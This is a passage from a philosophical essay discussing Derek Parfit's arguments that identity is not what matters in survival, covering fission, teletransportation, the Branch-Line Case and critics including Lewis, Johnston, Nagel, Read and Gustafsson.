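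A defender could say instead that what matters is that it is *not false* that a future person is oneself. This blocks the argument, but as Gustafsson points out, the resulting view is no longer the common-sense one that people are concerned about themselves.

### Lewis's two people

Lewis agreed with Parfit that R is what matters and that fission preserves it, but he thought identity is what matters too. On his theory, people are made up of short-lived temporal parts called person-stages. If S is the stage before fission and S1 and S2 are the stages after it, there are two people all along. C1 consists of S and S1, and C2 consists of S and S2. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share a stretch before a fork. Before the operation we can normally count them as one person, because they have shared every stage so far.

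Lewis calls two stages I-related if they belong to a single person. S is I-related to S1 because both belong to C1, and to S2 because both belong to C2, but S1 and S2 are not I-related because no one person includes both. The R-relation holds between the same stages, provided that it does not link the two branches to each other. Lewis therefore says that the I-relation and the R-relation are the same, so caring about R is the same as caring about identity.

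In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit asked what this means for C1. C1's present stage, S, is R-related to S2, which is not a stage of C1. If R is what matters, S2 has the relation to S that matters in C1's survival, but if identity is what matters, S2 does not help C1 survive. Lewis had shown that any two R-related stages are both stages of some person. To reconcile the two views, Lewis needed to show that every stage R-related to a person's present stage belongs to that same person. Parfit also found it odd to count someone who seems to be one ordinary person as two because of what will happen later, which he compared to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

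Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered with a case in which C1 dies soon after fission and C2 lives for many years. Before the operation, S contains a wish to survive, which C1 and C2 share because S does the thinking for both. Lewis argued that a single thought cannot be both a self-interested wish for C1's survival and a self-interested wish for C2's, so neither can have a perfectly ordinary wish for his own survival. The closest they can come is a plural wish, either that at least one of them survives or that both do.

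Only C2 lives on, so the wish for both to survive fails for C1 and C2 alike. Lewis thought C2, at least, clearly has what matters, so what matters cannot be the fulfillment of that wish. C1 also shares the wish for at least one of them to survive, which comes true. As a test, Lewis describes a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. The company regularly records your mind and, if you die, plays the latest recording into a blank brain. If this would satisfy you, apart from any worries about the new body, your wish is mainly that at least one of you survives.

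*Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival* (Roache 2010) cites Theodore Sider's objection that, on Lewis's view, one person's wish to survive would come true because of what happens to someone else. This is far from common sense and quite close to Parfit's view that there should be at least one future person R-related to him. Lewis can still say that identity is what matters, but C2's survival has to be enough for C1.

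Eugene Mills avoids this result by giving C1 and C2 separate but exactly similar streams of consciousness before fission, so that each can wish for his own survival. There are then two sets of experiences where there seemed to be one. Simon Langford tried to avoid this duplication in *How to defend the cohabitation theory* (2007). Roache reports that he holds that only a person's own stages have what matters for that person's survival, so S2 does not have what matters for C1's. But S2 is R-related to C1's current stage, and if that is not enough, it is hard to see how R can be what matters.

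Roache has a different objection to all these theories. If C1 and C2 share a body before fission, neither of them can die before it, because without fission there would only ever have been one person. Ordinary people have no such guarantee, so she thinks C1 and C2 cannot be concerned about their survival in the way ordinary people are. She considers the reply that a future prime minister cannot die before the election either. She answers that he would have existed even if he had lost, whereas C1 and C2 would not have existed as two people without the fission.

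I find this less damaging than Parfit's objection. The guarantee is purely logical and doesn't prevent anyone from being shot. Someone who doesn't know whether the operation will go ahead also doesn't know whether the guarantee applies, and has ordinary reasons to be afraid.

### One odd case

Mark Johnston accepts Parfit's judgement about fission. Garrett reports that Johnston would not make a significant sacrifice to ensure that only one of the transplants worked, even though only then would he determinately survive. But Johnston denies that this shows anything about ordinary life, where identity could still be what matters. Our special concern for the future normally presupposes that identity is determinate and that only one person will carry on our mental life. Neither is true in fission, so caring about both people is "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case".

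Parfit finds the emphasis on determinacy implausible. He asks why, if it would matter greatly that he was determinately dead, it would not matter that he was not determinately alive. Garrett objects that Johnston never shows that our concern presupposes a single continuer, since the two may simply have always occurred together. This is a fair criticism, but Parfit also needs a reason to generalise from fission to ordinary survival.

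In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit argues that identity is not what matters because it just consists in facts about physical and psychological continuity, and if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter. Johnston calls this the Argument from Below. Parfit illustrates it with a man who is paralysed and whose twin brother is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his brother's body. People who think that a person is his body would say that the man dies. But if they thought he would survive, they would regard the new body as just a larger transplant. Parfit thinks that if replacing everything below the neck is unimportant in itself, and the man's ceasing to exist consists in nothing more, then his ceasing to exist is unimportant too.

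Johnston thinks a fact can also get its importance from what it makes up, so continuity can matter because it makes up someone's identity. A painting can likewise be valuable in itself even though its paint and canvas are not. He adds that if physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles, which do not matter in themselves. Parfit's principle would then imply that nothing matters.

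Parfit replies that his principle covers only cases where the higher-level fact is merely conceptual. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill learns nothing about the trees by hearing that they form a copse. He thinks identity is related to continuity in this way, but that facts about people are not related to facts about particles like this, because nobody could work out everything about a person just from knowing how particles move and what words mean.

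Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism*, thinks this reply fails. He cites Johnston's answer that reductionism is not a conceptual truth. Parfit seems to concede this when he says that evidence of reincarnation could have counted against reductionism. Hidalgo therefore uses a more radical, Buddhist form of reductionism to defend the claim that identity is not what matters.

I think Parfit has an answer to this. He says that anyone who knows the facts about continuity could work out the facts about identity, provided they understand the concept of a person *and are not mistaken about what people are*. We may need evidence to rule out souls, but once we have, the step from continuity to identity could still be conceptual. Even then, Johnston could deny that merely conceptual facts never matter. Parfit's best case against him is a patient who will never regain consciousness but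 whose heart is still beating. If the heartbeat has no value in itself, Parfit sees no reason to keep it going just because we can then call the patient alive.

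## Teletransportation, the Branch-Line Case and how far the conclusion reaches

Parfit wants to show that what matters is Relation R, whatever causes it. My Division cannot show this, because half of the original brain survives in each of the resulting people. He needs a case in which none of the original brain survives.

Part Three of *Reasons and Persons* opens with a story in which Parfit steps into a teletransporter and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. Three minutes later it reaches a second machine, which builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars is Parfit's Replica. He seems to remember pressing the button a moment ago, and he even has the cut on his lip from Parfit's shave that morning. Parfit calls this case Simple Teletransportation.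 Some readers of science fiction think of it as a fast way to travel, and others think that the man who pressed the button is dead.

After several years of such journeys, he presses the button and stays awake. Staff tell him that the New Scanner copies people without destroying them, but that it seems to damage hearts and he should expect his own to fail within days. His Replica on Mars is healthy and has forty years ahead of him. The two talk by television. This is the Branch-Line Case, in which the rest of Parfit's life is a short branch off a main line that continues through the Replica.

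In Simple Teletransportation, the traveller's brain does not continue to exist, but he has only one successor, so his being that Replica is consistent with the logic of identity. The Branch-Line Case involves asymmetrical branching. The man on Earth and his Replica are alive at the same time, and the Replica will have no memory of what the man thinks and does in his last days. Parfit holds that both prospects are about as good as ordinary survival.

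### The right kind of cause

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the Psychological Criterion by the causes of psychological continuity they allow. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause at all. If the teletransporter works every time, the traveller dies according to the Narrow version and wakes up on Mars according to the other two. If it usually fails but occasionally produces a perfect Replica, only the Widest version implies that the traveller survives when it works.

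Parfit defends the wider versions with an analogy. Suppose a blind woman receives artificial eyes, each with a lens and a microcomputer that sends the optic nerve the same signals a natural eye would send. Her visual experiences are normal, and they give her true beliefs about what is in front of her. What she has is just as good as sight, even if we refuse to call it seeing because its cause is abnormal. The reliability of the cause matters only before we know whether it has worked. If a treatment that usually does nothing cures a few patients completely, they are as healthy as they would be if a reliable treatment had cured them.

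The analogy works for eyes because people value eyes for what they do. Someone might value their own continued existence differently, as collectors prefer an original painting to a perfect copy. Parfit concedes that a mild preference for one's present brain to reach Mars need not be irrational, since it could be like wanting to keep one's own wedding ring rather than an exactly similar one. He thinks it would be irrational to care a great deal, because the brain has no special standing apart from its function. People don't mind receiving a new heart that works as well as the old one. If the brain differs from the heart because it carries Relation R, a duplicate that carries R equally well should be good enough.

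He also relies on the Argument from Below, which Johnston rejects. On this argument, the fact that the Replica is not Parfit would just consist in the lack of physical continuity and the resulting abnormal cause, so only those two facts could matter. The comparison with the heart is the better argument because it doesn't need this principle.

### Nagel's brain

Thomas Nagel suggested that, given what we know, a person is really whatever causes their psychological continuity, namely their brain. He imagined a machine that would destroy his brain and produce a replica of him, and concluded that he would not survive.

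Parfit replies with two operations on a patient whose brain cells all have a defect that will eventually kill him. In the first, a surgeon replaces the brain a hundredth at a time. In the second, the surgeon removes all the old parts and then inserts the same replacements. Parfit assumes that a brain can survive gradual replacement, as a ship can, because each new part joins a brain that already exists. On this assumption, the patient's brain survives the first operation but not the second. If he is his brain, and identity is what matters, then whether he lives or dies depends only on the order in which the surgeon removes and inserts the parts.

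Nagel could reject the assumption and say that the patient dies in both cases. But then the patient must stop existing at some point in a series of a hundred small operations, none of which makes a noticeable difference to him. The Combined Spectrum raises this same difficulty for sharp lines. Parfit admits that his answers do not show Nagel's view to be false.

Parfit has a fallback that uses Nagel's own idea of a series-person, which is a series of embodied brains, each R-related to the next. Nagel imagines a community in which everyone over thirty enters a replicating machine once a year and comes out with a young body. On Nagel's view, a person would not survive this but a series-person would, and it would be rational for series-persons to use the machine. Parfit says that from that page on his pronouns refer to series-persons, and he calls the one writing the book "Phoenix Parfit". This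 is ingenious, but it would not reassure the person Derek Parfit, who still has reason to fear the green button if Nagel is right.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 40% of the 1,576 philosophers who answered the question about teletransportation accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation with new matter is death, while 35% favoured survival. A larger share, 44%, favoured a psychological view of personal identity, so some supporters of that view presumably do not believe that the traveller survives. They may hold something like the Narrow version. The survey asked only whether the traveller survives, which isn't Parfit's question, so someone could answer "death" and still agree with him that it would be silly to pay much more for a seat on a spaceship.

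### A few days on the Branch Line

The man on Earth is in a worse position than the traveller in the first story. He is about to die, he can see that his Replica is someone else, and the Replica is psychologically continuous only with him as he was when he pressed the button. Parfit distinguishes two things that make this prospect alarming and tries to show that each is harmless.

The first is that his last days will leave no trace in the Replica's mind. Some sleeping pills cause retrograde amnesia. A person who takes one stays awake for an hour, but the next morning remembers nothing of the second half-hour. Parfit had taken such pills, and during the forgotten half-hour he was on a psychological branch line. If he solved a practical problem then, he would not remember the solution, so he had to write himself a letter as though to another person. He once found such a letter under his razor.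 Few people would regard the end of that half-hour as anything like death.

The second is the overlap between the two lives. To address it, Parfit returns to the Physics Exam, in which each half of his divided mind is unaware of the other's calculation, though both are his. The man on Earth could likewise think of the Replica as a second stream of consciousness that he cannot currently feel. Parfit concludes that if the overlap is short, the relation between them contains almost everything that matters. If the Replica had been living his own life for forty years, the dying man's prospect would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival.

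In the Branch-Line Case, one stream of consciousness stops for good while another carries on elsewhere. Neither analogy includes this, the most frightening part of the case. The man who takes the pill has only one stream, and the two streams in the exam rejoin. The exam would be a closer match if one half of the mind fell asleep before the reunion and lost its calculation for ever. Most candidates would probably be annoyed rather than terrified, which helps Parfit. But they would still have the brain and body they started with, so the comparison will persuade only people who already agree with him that the brain doesn't matter in itself.

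Parfit grants that the Branch-Line Case is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. Before he presses the button, he can look forward to forty years on the main line. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back up the Branch Line to the moment of the scan, and then forward through the Replica's life. He thinks it is unsurprising that people find this difficult, so he does not count the difficulty as an argument against his view.

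### The conversation with the Replica

In *The Tale Parfit Tells*, Rupert Read (2015) draws a different conclusion from the story. He thinks that people become who they are partly through dealing with others, so the man on Earth and the man on Mars are different people as soon as they start to talk. One has to come to terms with his own death, and the other with somebody else's. Putting them on different planets makes this easy to overlook, so Read also uses an example in which the two are close together. In Christopher Nolan's film *The Prestige*, a magician called Angier owns a machine that leaves one Angier where he stood and puts another across the room. The first time it works, one Angier shoots the other. After that, he performs the trick every night, and the Angier who stays behind falls through a trapdoor and drowns in a tank.

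Read says that Parfit leaves out the conversation between the two men, but Parfit continues the story a page later. The Replica promises to look after Parfit's wife and children and to finish his book. Parfit, who had recently tried such thoughts on a dying friend, remarks on how little they console him. He also says outright that he and the Replica are two people. Read has to show that their being two people gives the dying man reason to regard his prospect as nearly as bad as death, and he relies on the horror of the scene to do so.

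Some of that horror fits Parfit's view. Before the trick, Angier is R-related to both the man who will drown and the man who will take the applause, so he has good reason to dread the drowning. He also says that it took courage to enter the machine without knowing which of the two he would be. This fear assumes that he will be one of them rather than the other, which Parfit found impossible to justify when the two successors are equal. Read expects Parfit to dismiss such reactions as intuitions we ought to overcome, and replies that Parfit must then explain why they are so hard to dislodge. Parfit's explanation is that people believe in a further fact. It is hard to tell whether that belief explains the look on the second Angier's face, or whether anyone about to die would look like that whatever they believed about identity.

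### Which way continuity runs

In *Fission, sameness, and survival*, Johanna Seibt argues that Parfit's definition of R makes it hold across the branches as well as along them, so that each product of a division would survive as the other. She calls this interbranch survival. She thinks it leaves Parfit with three bad options: his account of personal identity is circular, R does not capture what people ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of a person's branching is empty. She still thinks his argument can separate sameness from numerical identity.

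In 1971, Parfit required continuity to run in one direction through time, which rules out tracing it from one product back to the original person and then forward to the other. He leaves this rule out of the main definitions in his 1984 book but restates it later in the book.

But the man on the Branch Line seems to need the forbidden path, because his concern is supposed to run back to the moment of the scan and then forward to Mars. If a chain that turns round can preserve what matters in his case, it is hard to see why it cannot do so for Lefty and Righty, the two products of My Division. Each would then have reason to anticipate the other's old age as if it were his own. Parfit would answer that the overlap is brief in the first case and long in the second. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), calls this answer somewhat arbitrary and turns the problem into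 a dilemma for every purely psychological account of what matters.

His first case reverses Reid's story. An officer who captures a flag remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he still remembers the flogging but has forgotten the capture and everything after it. If memories are the only links that count, no chain runs forward from the officer to the general, and a one-directional account implies that the officer has no reason for special concern about the general. Gustafsson shows how odd this is with the sleeping pill. Suppose you swallowed a pill nearly an hour ago and now learn either that it was a deadly poison or that it will make you forget the last half-hour. The one-directional account implies that the two pieces of news are equally bad with respect to what matters in survival.

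Suppose, then, that a chain of connections can run back in time and forward again. The officer is linked to the general through the boy they both remember being. But Lefty is linked in the same way to Righty as an old man, through the person who divided. If the first chain is enough to justify special concern, so is the second, and hardly anyone believes that Lefty should feel about Righty's old age as he does about his own.

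Gustafsson considers three ways out:

- **Restrict the cause.** This cannot help while chains may turn round. The person who divides must be related in the right way to each of his successors, so both halves of the chain from Lefty to Righty already have the right kind of cause.
- **Ban branching.** A ban makes sense in an account of identity, but in an account of what matters it is ad hoc.
- **Keep one direction, but count lasting beliefs and desires as well as memories.** This reconnects the officer with the general, who still has many of his beliefs. But Lefty might publish a philosophical paper that persuades Righty of many of his deepest convictions, and Righty's beliefs would then depend causally on Lefty's. Enough links of that trivial sort would again give Lefty reason for special concern about Righty.

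The third route works, according to Gustafsson, only if beliefs have to persist through their normal cause or something like it, which involves a continuing brain. The account is then no longer purely psychological, and it is no longer clear that teletransportation preserves what matters. (Gustafsson himself thinks that what matters is the continuity of experience, which he does not count as a psychological link in this sense.)

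A defender of Parfit could look for a requirement looser than the normal cause but stricter than any cause. For example, a mental state might have to bring about its successor without going through the other person's perception and judgement. The scanner would meet this requirement because it copies a belief directly, while Lefty's paper would not, because it has to be read, understood and accepted. Parfit could not easily have accepted this requirement, since it gives up the claim that the cause is irrelevant. Jeff McMahan told Gustafsson that Parfit, when asked, did not even require a causal connection. On that view, a person who was exactly like you by coincidence would be as good as your own survival. The artificial eyes do not support this view, because what the woman sees depends on what is in front of her.

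### Fusion and the tree

Division shows that what matters in survival need not be a one-to-one relation. In 1971 Parfit thought that assuming it is one-to-one does little harm, because in real life the relations that matter are one-to-one. He thought it more damaging to assume that what matters is all-or-nothing, as identity is, and he used two further cases against that assumption.

In fusion, two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. This person quasi-remembers both lives, but their characters have to be combined. If one hates red hair and votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and votes Conservative, the resulting person is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. Some people might regard this as death, and Parfit finds that less absurd than regarding division as death, because the resulting person is not wholly like either of the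 original two. But many people welcome treatments that change their characters, and two people who planned to fuse could choose each other as carefully as couples choose whom to marry. Fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so Parfit concludes that what matters in survival can hold to some degree. In 1984 he added that the value of a fusion also depends on which features one loses. He later admitted that the case raises many doubts and that he had considered it only briefly.

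The second case involves beings like us who reproduce by dividing. The first, A, divides into two, each of those divides again, and after four rounds there are sixteen. Each division is an instance of Wiggins's case, so A's relation to either of the first two is as good as survival. Continuity is transitive and links A to all sixteen, but connectedness depends on direct links, which fade as memories weaken and ambitions give way to others. After enough time there may be no direct links left between A and one of the sixteen, and Parfit says that A is then as distant from that being as he himself is from his great-great-grandson. So if connectedness matters at all, the relation of being about as good as survival is not transitive.

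In 1971 Parfit suggested that connectedness matters more than continuity. By 1984 he thought that both matter and knew of no argument for ranking them. To show that continuity is not enough, he imagines that in two days he will remember only what happens tomorrow. Each day's memories would still link to the next, but he would deeply regret the loss, as most people would. He is surely right about the regret, but the example doesn't show enough, because special concern for one's future also includes fear. A woman who expects to lose her memories and then undergo a painful operation would probably dread the pain as much as ever. The memory loss makes her future worse, but it doesn't obviously give her less reason to fear that future as her own.

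### How good ordinary survival is

The claim that teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival leaves open how good either is. If survival with a further fact of identity would be worth 100, then without that fact both might be worth 100, or both might be worth 10. Parfit warns people who accept his argument not to simply transfer to R all the importance they used to give to identity. They may have thought identity so important only because they believed in the further fact. If there is no such fact, neither teletransportation nor an ordinary night's sleep preserves it.

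In *A Response*, Parfit reverses the comparison and says that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. If he will be in pain tomorrow, he should feel as he would about pain his Replica will suffer after his death. He applies the same reasoning to guilt. If he committed a crime before the scan, a court might convict his Replica, whom he names Backup, because Backup has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Most people would think Backup innocent because he isn't Parfit. But on the reductionist view, this only means that the connections have an abnormal cause, which seems too slight a fact to make anyone innocent. If guilt required the further fact that reductionists deny, everyone would be innocent, including Backup.

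Richard Swinburne, who believes in the further fact, thinks that without it we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. Parfit once answered that the continuities are like the moon, which is faint beside the sun in daytime but may be the brightest thing in the sky once the sun has set. In 1984 he conceded that Swinburne could reply that night is not day. Parfit's Extreme Claim is that R gives us no reason for special concern about our own future, and his Moderate Claim is that it does. He thought both were defensible and had found no argument that refuted either.
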